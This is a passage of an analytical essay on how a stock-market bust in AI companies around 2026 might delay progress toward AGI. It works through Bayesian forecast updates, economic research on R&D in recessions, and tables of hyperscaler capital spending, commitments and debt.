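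The factor of three is a guess the commenter gave without a calculation. The delay also depends on how fast compute is growing when labs try to catch up. The commenter expected growth to slow sharply around 2030, once the leading labs had about 10 gigawatts each, and then to come mainly from each dollar buying more compute. If growth had fallen to 1.5x a year by then, making up a threefold shortfall would take 2.7 years. So the same loss of compute could delay AI by about a year or by nearly three.

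A shortage of training text could make the lost compute matter less. The commenter thought text would probably run short for models trained with the compute available in 2028–2030, although labs might find ways around this. If they didn't, extra chips would improve those models less.

### Where the two views part

Some of the disagreement comes from picturing different busts, and each side could be right about the one it describes. Mowshowitz meant a fall in share prices that usually doesn't affect the technology. A commenter on *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* imagined a complete burst that ended the supply of easy money. The commenter thought labs would then struggle to pay for new models, even if today's kind of AI was close to matching people's general abilities.

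If spending on chips falls, the two views differ on how quickly it would recover. Unless the milestone is close, the case for a short delay depends on purchases then growing much faster than they did before the fall. The case for a delay of years requires only a slow recovery, not a collapse in purchases or a shrinking stock of chips.

The two views also differ on what labs would do with the compute they kept and how far better algorithms could make up for missing chips. A lab that protected research while cutting free services would do better than the proportional model predicts, and one that sold spare capacity to pay its debts would do worse.

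## What a bust would reveal about AI, as distinct from what it would cause

A crash could give people two reasons to expect advanced AI later. It might slow AI companies down by taking away money, and it might be evidence that the technology was further off than investors had thought. If a government replaced every lost dollar the day after the crash, only the second reason would remain.

In October 2025 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, asked how much a popped AI bubble would change views about near-term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The user already doubted that AGI was near. In a later post, a forum user wrote that a burst would be a strong signal that optimism about AI had been misplaced, and hoped it would make people re-examine the case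 for AGI from the beginning.

One respondent distinguished between finance as an input to AGI and finance as an indicator of it. They would lengthen their timelines significantly if the money ran out. But a crash might change their view only slightly as an indicator, because a bubble can pop for reasons that have little to do with AI models, such as export controls on rare earths or trouble at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They doubted that share prices were a better guide to AGI than direct information about what models can do and how widely people use them.

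### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods, with the funding companies have planned, would lead to AGI within five years. The forecaster also thinks a bust is 30% likely if this is true and 60% likely if it is false. In 100 possible worlds, current methods work in 50, and 15 of those have a bust. They fail in the other 50, and 30 of those have a bust. If a bust happens, the forecaster must be in one of the 45 worlds with a bust, and current methods work in only 15 of them:

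(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 33%

The forecast falls from 50% to 33%, even though the calculation doesn't include any effect of lost money. The update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, so the forecast would still fall to 33% if a bust were 10% likely in one case and 20% likely in the other.

The person who distinguished input from indicator added that anyone who lengthens their timelines when markets collapse should shorten them when markets soar. In the example, likewise, the forecast should rise to 64% if no bust comes, because current methods work in 35 of the 55 worlds without one.

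The two changes needn't be the same size, though. If a bust is 5% likely when current methods work and 20% likely when they don't, a 50% forecast that they work falls to 20% after a bust but rises only to 54% without one. The later forum post argued for a similar asymmetry by comparing AI investment with chess. A computer that can't play chess is clearly far from AGI, but one that can play may be far from it too. According to the post, investors were betting on fairly ordinary office and shopping software, so AGI would look very distant if AI couldn't deliver even that. This argument is reasonable if the software doesn't work, but much weaker if it works and its makers can't earn enough from it.

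### Different causes, different updates

The 30% and 60% in the example cover every kind of bust. The table splits them by cause, using invented figures that add up to the same totals.

| Cause of the bust | Chance if current methods work | Chance if they don't | What 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stall in capability | 5% | 30% | 14% |
| Weak revenue | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| Interest rates or local opposition to data centres | 15% | 15% | 50% |

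A stall in capability changes the forecast most because it is direct evidence about the technology. One commenter on *Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble* expected the bubble to pop once it became clear that METR's time horizons had gone back to doubling every seven months. In a case like that, forecasters would learn little from the crash that they couldn't learn from the time horizons.

Weak revenue is harder to interpret. *Umetna inteligenca pretresa borze*, a Slovenian article in Delo, describes how Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo compared forecasts for AI suppliers with forecasts for their customers. The suppliers' yearly cash flow was forecast to double between 2025 and 2028, to about $2.4 trillion, but analysts covering other industries expected much more modest growth for those companies. Slok concluded that either the customers would earn far more than their analysts expected,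 or the forecasts for the suppliers were too optimistic. If the supplier forecasts were too optimistic, AI may be less useful than its suppliers hope.

But suppliers can also earn little from a very useful product if they must sell it cheaply. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a LessWrong post about large language models (LLMs), points out that free models trail the best ones by a few months to a year, which limits what the leading companies can charge. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry, has warned of price wars since 2023. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he blames missing profits partly on competition between companies that use very similar techniques.

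Interest rates and local opposition are poor evidence about AGI, but they can still delay it. In *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, the Financial Times columnist Katie Martin quotes a strategist at Citadel Securities after American voters backed restrictions on data centres in November 2026. He expected developers to move some projects to friendlier states, but thought finding new sites and power could cause material delays.

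A crash could even be a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. In *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?*, Thompson (2026) raises the possibility that AGI would hurt Nvidia, whose chips helped make it possible. If AI made it much easier to design rival chips, for example, Nvidia's shares might fall because AI was advancing quickly.

*Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (The Standard, 2026) reports that analysts blamed the autumn 2026 sell-off on the votes against data centres, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, and doubts about debt and profits. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, adds high interest rates and calls the fall a verdict on how AI is financed. With the invented figures, a bust with causes like these would lower the forecast from 50% to somewhere between 40% and 50%.

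### Would a bust vindicate the sceptics of scaling?

Scaling means improving models by training them with more compute and data. The user who asked the forum question thought it was faltering because each tenfold increase in compute brought a smaller practical gain and was harder to pay for, and because models were probably approaching the limit of the available data. If so, AI would not raise productivity as investors expected, and the investment would collapse. On this view, a bust would confirm that scaling had failed. Another forum post, *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, also combines financial warning signs with technical ones.

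*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* makes the strongest form of this inference. It argues that if LLMs were a quick path to AGI, there would certainly be no bubble, so a bubble would show that they are not. In the worked example, this sets the chance of a bust to zero if current methods work, so a bust would lower the forecast from 50% to 0%. But the post also concedes that AI could be completely transformational while the companies that make it fail to capture the value, so a bust could happen even if current methods work. With a 10% chance of a bust if they work, and still 60% if they don't, a bust would lower the forecast to 14%.

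A commenter on the post objected that a bust wouldn't show that the scaling laws had ended. These laws describe how a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as training compute rises. They don't predict how much compute companies will buy. A bust could therefore stop companies from training larger models even if those models would have been better. The post's author replied that successive models had improved without overcoming their basic limitations, and that they still failed on problems unlike those in their training data. So the two disagreed less about the scaling laws than about whether better text prediction would ever lead to AGI.

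Results from 2026 are evidence against a general stall. METR's time horizons had begun growing faster by January, although the post described progress outside coding as slow. In late October, when AI shares were already falling, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first on a new index of benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* that Carbon looked like a large leap over a model Google had announced two weeks earlier, though the public couldn't yet use Carbon.

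By early December, American security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and hacking. Eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, took this as a warning that AI would gain abilities people hadn't considered, although he was waiting for clearer details.

Other results fit the sceptics' narrower claim that some limitations remain. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways, and models were still weak at tasks that need judgment in METR's November tests. OpenAI also published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed using it to track progress. This is closer to a test of the scaling laws, but newer models also have better algorithms and data, so a steady improvement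 wouldn't show how much came from compute.

Marcus responds differently to the 2026 results, arguing that AI companies stopped relying on larger models in late 2023 and began surrounding them with conventional software, according to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026). This software, called a harness, carries out the model's requests and controls what information the model receives. After Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, researchers estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program performs it.

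If Marcus is right, better AI products don't necessarily show that scaling works. But the 98.4% is a share of the harness's code, which did not include the model, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the harness. If he is right that conventional software around the model has driven much of the progress, a long delay is also less likely, because companies could continue that work with less compute.

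His own explanation of the crash is mostly financial. In *Game over, man?* (2026), he wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped because Nvidia was unlikely to keep financing its customers and because AI companies, with no lasting technical advantage over one another, were struggling to make a profit. A few days earlier, he had conceded that AI might be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Such a bust would support his financial warnings much more than his doubts about scaling.

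Ed Zitron, another prominent critic, also objects largely to the cost. In the Carnegie Endowment's *AI's biggest skeptic sees a bubble*, an interviewer asked him whether someone who believes there is a bubble must also think the technology is bad. He said that language models were not a bad idea on their face, but complained that they cost five to ten times their revenue.

### Markets have misjudged sound technologies before

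The usual reply to the sceptics is that good technologies have often had bubbles. Martin thinks AI clearly works, but points out that the internet also worked and still crashed the markets. The economist Jared Bernstein, in *AI Bubble Update*, gives railways and electricity as further examples. He thinks investors overbuilt in each case, but he still expects AI to bring "economically transformational benefits".

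Markets also fall for reasons unrelated to any one technology. Mowshowitz counted about five times in fifty years when the wider stock market fell by around 20% and stayed down for six months. So there is some chance of a crash however well AI is going.

A change of mood is not a reliable guide to AI progress either. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) described a mounting backlash against AI and reported the view that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was coming to see the bet on AGI as a bad one. Around the same time, METR's time horizons were growing unusually fast.

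These examples show that a bust can happen even when a technology is sound, so sceptics couldn't treat an AI bust as proof that the technology is unsound. The examples don't show that busts are equally likely whether or not the technology is sound, so a bust could still be some evidence against AI. Bubbles have also formed in things that never became very productive, such as tulip bulbs, which Bernstein mentions. The comparison with the internet supports the claim that AI will be useful, which is much weaker than the claim that AGI is near. A forecaster could accept that AI will matter as much as the internet and still take a crash as a reason to expect AGI later.

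### Counting both effects without counting them twice

Return to the forecaster who lowered the chance that current methods would work from 50% to 33%. Suppose that if they do work, the loss of funding leaves a 60% chance that AGI still arrives within five years. If they don't work, AGI won't arrive in that time anyway. The chance of AGI within five years is then

1/3 × 0.6 = 20%

A forecaster who subtracts both effects in full gets 13%, which is too low. The evidence takes 17 percentage points off the original 50%, and the loss of funding, also calculated from 50%, takes off another 20. This wrongly counts delays in worlds where AGI wasn't coming within five years anyway. A loss of funding can only make AGI miss the deadline if AGI would otherwise have met it.

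The same mistake is harder to notice when the forecaster starts with arrival dates. Someone who asks how likely a bust is if AGI arrives within five years will choose a low figure, partly because a bust might stop AGI from arriving in time. In the example, that figure is about 20% rather than 30%, and the forecast for AGI before the bust is 44%, because it already allows for the chance of a bust. Updating on the bust lowers the AGI forecast to 20%, which already includes the effect of lost funding. Multiplying by 0.6 would count that effect twice and give 12%.

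To avoid this, a forecaster can first estimate the probability that current methods would have led to AGI with the planned funding, and revise it in light of the bust. They can then estimate the delay separately for the case where those methods would have worked and the case where they wouldn't. The delays may be quite different, because if more compute would not have led to AGI, losing that compute would not delay AGI by much.

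Suppose AGI is five years away if current methods work and fifteen if it needs new ideas. If the two cases are equally likely before a bust, the average forecast is 10 years. A two-year bust might delay AGI by 1.4 years in the first case, as in the earlier calculation, and by half a year in the second. If the bust is also evidence that raises the probability of the second case to two-thirds, the average rises to 11.7 years before counting the lost funding and 12.5 after. Assuming a 1.4-year delay in both cases would give 13.1 years.

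Forecasters can also count the same news twice. If they have already lengthened their timelines because of disappointing benchmarks or sales, a fall in share prices caused by the same news is no reason to lengthen them again. They can make a similar mistake with other people's forecasts. One LessWrong commenter expected that after a crash, the general feeling about AGI would flip from inevitable to impossible, and that many people would go along with it. If they did, a hundred longer forecasts might contain little more information than the crash itself.

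## Whether large firms cut research and investment in downturns

The case for a short delay relies on a few very rich companies continuing to buy chips after investors lose interest. In past downturns, large firms have usually protected their research budgets and cut their capital expenditure. That pattern is less reassuring for AI research than for research in most industries, because AI researchers depend on chips, which are capital expenditure.

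### Why research falls in recessions

Research and development (R&D) is procyclical, meaning it rises in booms and falls in recessions. In theory, firms should instead do more R&D in a recession, because moving an engineer from a current product to a new one costs the firm less when customers are buying little. Firms do seem to retrain workers and upgrade machines more in slumps, for roughly this reason.

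In *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* (2004), an earlier version of a paper published in 2007, economist Gadi Barlevy of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago compared the growth of American R&D with the growth of the economy over about fifty years. R&D growth declined in nearly all recession years before 1980. Afterwards, its declines matched recessions less closely, but R&D growth and economic growth still tended to move together.

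A shortage of cash and credit does not seem to fully explain why firms cut R&D in recessions. Barlevy tested this explanation by looking only at listed firms with a cash flow of at least $50 million, or a net worth of at least $150 million, in 1996 dollars. If a lack of money were the whole explanation, R&D at these firms should have followed the economy less closely. Instead, it followed the economy more closely, and its average growth fell in every recession. *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?* (Barlevy, 2005) reports that companies with at least 5,000 employees did 81% of the R&D that American industry funded and carried out between 1957 and 1998.

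His own explanation is that rivals learn from a new idea and soon compete away its profits, so a firm cares mostly about what the idea will earn in its first few years. Suppose a project costs a firm $80 million in lost output during a two-year slump, or $100 million in the boom that follows. The product earns $30 million a year in the slump and $60 million a year in the boom. If rivals copy it after two years, a firm that does the project in the slump earns $60 million and loses $20 million overall, while a firm that waits for the boom earns $120 million and gains $20 million. If nobody could ever copy the product, the firm would do better to start immediately, because the project would cost less and the product would earn money for two more years.

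A firm could also do the research in the slump and keep the result secret until the boom. Barlevy doubts that many do, because firms tend to apply for patents soon after a discovery.

By this reasoning, AI research should be unusually procyclical, because rivals in AI catch up within months. A 2014 study by Fabrizio and Tsolmon, which Sedgley, Burger and Tan cite, is consistent with this. It found that R&D is more procyclical in industries where products go out of date faster and patents protect them less. But Barlevy's explanation applies only if new products would earn less. It gives a lab no reason to postpone research if share prices crash while customers keep paying for better models. A glut of chips would also make research cheaper, and lower cost is the original argument for doing more research in a slump.

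A correlation between R&D and the economy doesn't show that recessions cause all the cuts in R&D. In *On the Cyclicality of R&D*, Ouyang (2007) considers improvements in technology as another possible reason the two move together. A run of good ideas could raise both output and research, and both could fall when the ideas ran out.

### How credit constraints divide firms

A firm is credit-constrained if it can't borrow enough to pay for projects it considers worthwhile. Research is especially vulnerable because lenders can't seize an unfinished idea if the borrower defaults, as they could a factory or a chip. In a recession, a firm's profits fall just as lenders become more cautious. A credit-constrained firm then has to stop even promising research unless it has savings to fund it.

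The best evidence that firms' responses depend on their access to credit comes from France. *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment: Evidence from France* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) followed 13,000 firms from 1994 to 2004. It identified constrained firms partly from missed payments to suppliers, and compared changes in each firm's R&D with changes in its sales. Unconstrained firms' R&D rose when sales fell, as the theory predicts, but as constraints tightened, R&D began to rise and fall with sales. That shift occurred only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets. The most constrained firms cut R&D sharply in bad times and didn't raise it by as much in good times, so repeated ups and downs reduced their average R&D.

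This seems to contradict Barlevy, who found that R&D was procyclical even at firms with plenty of money. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Barlevy compared the growth of R&D at large American companies with the growth of the whole economy, whereas the French study used each firm's own sales. An earlier version of the French study also reported R&D as a share of total investment. That share can rise in a recession even as R&D falls, if the firm cuts spending on buildings and machines by a larger proportion. A rising R&D share at an AI company would therefore be little reassurance if its total investment were shrinking.

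*Financing innovation and growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) estimated how R&D at American high-tech firms in the dot-com years responded to cash flow and to money from selling shares. Both had significant effects at young firms but not at mature ones. The effects at young firms were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the R&D boom of the 1990s.

Brown and Petersen (2007), in *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector*, found the same division in the downturn. They studied six high-tech manufacturing industries, including drugs, computers and electronic components. R&D at companies that had gone public since 1970 rose and fell with the money available from selling shares around 2000, while R&D at older companies changed little. By 2000, the newer companies did more than half of all R&D in five of the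 six industries.

Savings can soften a downturn's effect on young firms' R&D. In *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing* (2011), Brown and Petersen estimate that young firms used their cash to reduce swings in R&D by about 75% between 1998 and 2002. At that rate, a firm that would otherwise have cut R&D by 40% would have cut it by about 10%. Firms use their savings this way because it is expensive to cut research and restart it later, when researchers have left and taken their knowledge with them.

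Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are mature firms in this sense, while OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to young firms. The studies therefore suggest that a fall in share prices alone would barely affect research at the four large companies. They are less informative about a fall in revenue, which Barlevy's evidence suggests would affect research even at rich firms.

The dot-com crash caused a short dip in total US research spending. The National Science Foundation's *Research and Development* reports that R&D fell 2.2% after inflation in 2002, its first decline in almost 50 years, then rose 3.9% in 2003 and a projected 4.7% in 2004. But R&D had been growing by about 6% a year in the late 1990s. If that pace had continued, spending in 2004 would have been about 12% higher than it was, and the gap was still growing. The earlier pace may not have been sustainable, so some of the shortfall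 would probably have happened without a crash.

### Eleven cases from three downturns

The table gives approximate figures from individual firms' annual reports for four consecutive financial years, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Cisco's in July. Amazon doesn't report R&D separately, so its figures are for a broader category of technology spending that includes some running costs.

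| Company and financial years | Capital expenditure | R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2000–2003 | 6.7, 7.3, 4.7, 3.7 | 3.9, 3.8, 4.0, 4.4 |
| Cisco, 2000–2003 | 1.1, 2.3, 2.6, 0.7 | 2.7, 3.9, 3.4, 3.1 |
| Microsoft, 2000–2003 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.8, 4.4, 4.3, 4.7 |
| Google, 2007–2010 | 2.4, 2.4, 0.8, 4.0 | 2.1, 2.8, 2.8, 3.8 |
| Microsoft, 2008–2011 | 3.2, 3.1, 2.0, 2.4 | 8.2, 9.0, 8.7, 9.0 |
| Amazon, 2007–2010 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.7 |
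| Intel, 2007–2010 | 5.0, 5.2, 4.5, 5.2 | 5.8, 5.7, 5.7, 6.6 |
| Meta, 2021–2024 | 19.2, 32.0, 28.1, 39.2 | 24.7, 35.3, 38.5, 43.9 |
| Alphabet, 2021–2024 | 24.6, 31.5, 32.3, 52.5 | 31.6, 39.5, 45.4, 49.3 |
| Amazon, 2021–2024 | 61.1, 63.6, 52.7, 83.0 | 56.1, 73.2, 85.6, 88.5 |
| Microsoft, 2021–2024 | 20.6, 23.9, 28.1, 44.5 | 20.7, 24.5, 27.2, 29.5 |

Capital expenditure fell in eight of the eleven cases. R&D fell in five, but only Cisco cut it by more than about 3%.

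Cisco made equipment that carried internet traffic, and its revenue fell by about 15% in its 2002 financial year because telecom carriers stopped buying. It cut R&D spending by a fifth over two years, and that spending didn't return to its 2001 level until 2006. Cisco had billions of dollars in cash and no long-term debt, so a credit constraint can't explain the cut. The cut fits Barlevy's account better, because the customers for new products had disappeared.

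Intel, by contrast, increased capital expenditure in 2001, during the same downturn, even though its revenue fell by about a fifth, and it soon raised R&D as well. It then halved capital expenditure over the next two years and didn't return to the 2001 level until 2011. A company can therefore keep investing in the first year of a slump and still cut deeply later. The hyperscalers kept up their chip orders in late 2026, but that is only weak evidence about their spending in 2028.

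Google made the sharpest cut, reducing capital expenditure by about two-thirds in 2009. It had enough cash, since its operations brought in more than in 2008, but it decided it needed fewer new data centres and servers. Its capital expenditure jumped to $4 billion in 2010, but nearly $2 billion of that was for an office building in Manhattan, and the rest only roughly matched the level before the cut. Microsoft's spending recovered more slowly and didn't exceed its 2008 level until the company's 2013 financial year. The recession had little effect on Amazon, which nearly tripled its capital expenditure in 2010.

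The 2022–23 downturn, mainly a fall in technology shares as interest rates rose, is the closest precedent because it involved the same companies. None of the four cut R&D. Amazon reduced capital expenditure by 17%, mostly because it had built too many warehouses during the pandemic. Alphabet's barely grew, and Microsoft's kept rising. All four then increased spending sharply in 2024 to meet the demand for AI that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The pause was short partly because a new technology happened to arrive. If AI itself disappoints, companies will need some other reason to start building again.

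### Meta's change of plans in 2022 and 2023

Investors can change a company's plans quickly, as they did at Meta in 2022. Meta's shares fell about 64% that year as advertising revenue weakened while the company spent heavily on data centres and virtual reality. In October the investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter asking Meta to cut staff by at least 20% and capital expenditure by at least $5 billion a year. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes, so no investor could force him to agree.

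Two days later, Meta said it expected capital expenditure of $34–39 billion in 2023, up from about $32 billion in 2022. Its free cash flow (cash from operations less capital expenditure) had dropped to $173 million in the latest quarter. Its shares lost almost a quarter of their value the next day.

In November Meta announced 11,000 redundancies, about 13% of its staff, and lowered the top of its spending range to $37 billion. It made a larger cut in February 2023, lowering the range to $30–33 billion, which it said was because it was moving to a cheaper data-centre design that could handle both AI and other work. Its shares rose by more than a fifth the next day. In March it announced another 10,000 redundancies, and in July it lowered the range to $27–30 billion. Meta attributed this cut partly to savings on non-AI servers and partly to delays that would push some spending into 2024.

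Meta spent about $28 billion on capital expenditure in 2023, 12% less than in 2022 and 23% less than the midpoint of its original forecast. Its R&D spending still rose by 9%. In 2024 its capital expenditure reached $39 billion, well above the earlier peak.

Most of Meta's retreat took about nine months, and the cut itself lasted a year. Meta protected AI during this time by changing its data centres to suit AI and saving on other servers. Hyperscalers would find this harder in an AI investment bust, because most of what they are now building is for AI, so they have less other spending to cut.

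### The plans for 2026

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026, with SpaceX accounting for up to $88 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how the other four changed their plans during the year. The table shows these plans alongside the four companies' free cash flow in the September quarter, in billions of dollars.

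| Company | Plan for 2026 in January | Plan in October | Free cash flow, September quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | about −35 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 | 18.6 |

The cash-flow figures for Amazon and Microsoft come from Singh's *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?*, and those for Alphabet and Meta come from *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI*, an article on a German investment website. A year earlier, Amazon's free cash flow had been slightly positive, at $430 million.

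The companies' spending plans rose by at least $80 billion between January and July and then stopped rising. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion of spending by the end of September, so the October plans leave roughly $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter. That is about the same as the $210 billion the companies spent in the third quarter, which was 22% more than they spent in the second.

Some of the extra spending covers higher prices rather than more chips. Meta attributed an earlier increase in its planned spending to more expensive components, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. If a bust made memory and chips cheaper again, a company could cut its spending without a proportional cut in the compute it buys.

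The September figures also show roughly what would happen if the companies could raise no outside money and used none of their reserves. Amazon would have had to cut its capital spending of $77.3 billion for the quarter by nearly half, and Alphabet would have had to cut its $51.4 billion by about 18%. Each would still have had around $42 billion a quarter, or about $170 billion a year. That is more than either spent in 2025, when Amazon spent $131.8 billion and Alphabet less than $101 billion. One quarter is a shaky basis for a yearly figure, particularly for Amazon, which spent $18.6 billion more than analysts expected. But it suggests that losing outside money would slow the growth of both companies' spending without forcing it back to the level of a year earlier.

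Hyperscalers' ability to keep investing through a downturn depends on their operations continuing to bring in as much cash. Some of that cash comes from AI labs that rent computers from them and have relied on investors for funding. If the labs stopped paying, the hyperscalers would lose revenue just as they lost access to cheap funding.

Most other customers seemed committed to AI spending in 2026. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies from May to July, and 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year, while none planned a cut. But companies can change a budget more easily than a construction project, and the executives answered before the sell-off.

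### How firm the commitments are

According to Singh, by autumn 2026 Meta had promised to spend $825 billion in future years and Alphabet more than $1 trillion. These sums are nearly six times Meta's 2026 capital expenditure and about five times Alphabet's. They do not necessarily guarantee that the data centres will be built if share prices fall.

Large technology companies' spending commitments guarantee less investment than their totals. The totals can include leases, equipment orders, electricity and rented computing power, and much of the money falls due years from now. Estimates also vary with what analysts include. Singh cites a Nikkei Asia study that put the off-balance-sheet commitments of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at $1.65 trillion, eight times the figure from about four years earlier. Moody's counted $2.8 trillion for the five largest American hyperscalers in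 mid-2026, according to Key4biz.

How easily a company can cancel a planned investment depends on the kind of contract, and most of the terms are private. A company building its own data centre can usually stop, though it loses what it has already spent and may owe its contractors compensation. Meta did this in 2022 when it changed its data-centre designs, and the abandoned projects cost it about $1.3 billion. That was small compared with the $32 billion it spent on capital projects that year.

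An order for chips or memory may require a deposit or a cancellation fee. If other buyers are waiting, the supplier can sell them the parts and may be glad to release the original buyer. When many buyers want to cancel at once, the supplier has nobody else to sell to and more reason to insist on payment. It may still agree to deliver later to a customer as large as Microsoft, because it wants future orders. In a bust, firms are therefore more likely to get delays than refunds.

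Leases are usually the hardest commitments to escape. A data-centre lease often runs for ten years or more, and the tenant owes rent whether or not it fills the building with chips. Before a lease begins, the tenant may be able to leave if the landlord delivers the building late or can't supply the promised power. In early 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of capacity, partly because of such delays, and had let some preliminary agreements lapse. Microsoft's total spending kept rising, so a cancelled lease doesn't necessarily mean a smaller budget. Some agreements to rent chips, such as Anthropic's and Google's with SpaceX, are much easier to end.

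A company with a non-cancellable data-centre lease could still leave some halls empty instead of buying chips for them. Chips account for much of a data centre's cost, but they don't last as long as the building. These commitments therefore probably protect building construction in 2027 better than they protect compute purchases in 2028.

### More spending for each dollar of cash

The most important difference from earlier downturns is that the companies now spend a much larger share of their operating cash flow on capital expenditure. That share was about 15% for Microsoft in its 2008 financial year and about 30% for Google in 2008. It was about 54% for Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft together in 2022, and 116% for the five companies that PYMNTS tracked in autumn 2026, which include Oracle but not SpaceX.

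Intel spent more than 80% of its operating cash flow on capital projects in 2001, and Amazon spent more than 100% in 2022. Both reduced capital expenditure the following year. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that companies with little spare cash cut investment faster in a downturn.

Google could have kept building in 2009 but chose not to. A company in 2027 might have to cut even if it wanted to build, because it relies on lenders or shareholders for part of the money. Cuts have also become more attractive to shareholders. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), D.A. Davidson analyst Gil Luria said that if AI progress slowed, the hyperscalers would "all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Revenue from the existing machines would continue while spending fell, as happened when Amazon slowed its warehouse building. PYMNTS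 reported that only 16% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020.

Each company also worries about what the others would do. The analyst Dan Ives argued in Roytburg's article that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. A hyperscaler that cut alone would save money but might lose customers to a rival with more chips. That risk shrinks if its rivals cut too, so a cut by one large company would threaten AI investment more than its share of the spending suggests, because it would make it safer for others to follow.

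Moody's thinks most hyperscalers could take on more debt, but warns that higher financing costs might eventually restrain spending if cash flow keeps lagging behind investment. This would affect the companies with the least financial flexibility first. Microsoft would probably be affected last because it has positive free cash flow.

### What the first plans for 2027 could show

Even after the sell-off, forecasters expected spending to rise in 2027. A 27 November note from the brokerage JM Financial, summarised by NDTV Profit, gave projections of about $730 billion in 2026 and $935 billion in 2027 for the four largest American cloud companies, a rise of 28%. The German article puts the rise from 2025 to 2026 at about 90%, though on a narrower measure. So forecasters already expected growth to slow sharply without a bust. Moody's also expected slower growth in its November outlook, according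 to the Vietnamese article *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* in Báo Mới.

Other forecasts are much higher. In October the research firm TrendForce expected nine companies, four of them Chinese, to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The German article reports expectations of more than $300 billion for Alphabet and $225–250 billion for Meta. If both are right, a total of $935 billion would leave no more than about $410 billion for Amazon and Microsoft combined, barely more than the $390 billion they planned for 2026. Either some analysts expect those two companies' spending to level off, or the forecasts are inconsistent.

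The $935 billion figure is the baseline for judging a cut. The calculation uses the earlier example, in which a company owns 15 units of compute and bought 8 of them in the latest year, and again assumes that a dollar buys 40% more compute each year. The table applies past cuts to the four companies' 2027 spending. The delay is how far behind the baseline the compute stock would be at the end of that year.

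| Spending in 2027 | Amount | Growth in the compute stock | Delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast, up 28% | $935 billion | 96% | None |
| Same as in 2026 | $730 billion | 75% | 2 months |
| Down 12%, like Meta in 2023 | About $640 billion | 66% | 3 months |
| Down by two-thirds, like Google in 2009 | About $250 billion | 25% | 8 months |

These delays are shorter than those in the earlier table because forecasters no longer expect purchases to double. Like the earlier delays, they would grow unless spending caught up. The example also treats all capital expenditure as spending on chips, but a company could cut construction to protect its chip purchases, or do the reverse.

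The first real test will come in late January 2027, when the large cloud companies are due to give their spending plans for the year alongside their results. Alphabet has told investors that it expects a "significant" rise, so a flat plan would be a clear change of direction. A plan slightly below analysts' forecasts would be much weaker evidence of a change, because the forecasts vary so widely. The reason a company gives will also matter, as it did with Microsoft's October reduction.

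January's figures won't be final. In 2026 the four companies' plans rose by at least $80 billion in six months. In 2023 Meta spent about $6 billion less than the bottom of the range it first announced, and most of that reduction came after January.

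## The borrowed money behind AI data centres and the sell-off of autumn 2026

Amazon and Alphabet could keep buying many chips without outside money, but some of the companies that build data centres for AI labs could buy almost none. The amount of compute lost in a credit crunch would depend on how much data-centre construction relies on debt and who the lenders are.

Mills (2026) writes in *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* that debt now funds a third of AI capital expenditure, but the article Mills links to is a Goldman Sachs forecast that large technology companies will borrow more than a third of what they invest in AI in 2027. The share in 2026 is probably lower for the richest companies, since the five that PYMNTS tracked covered most of their latest spending with cash from operations.

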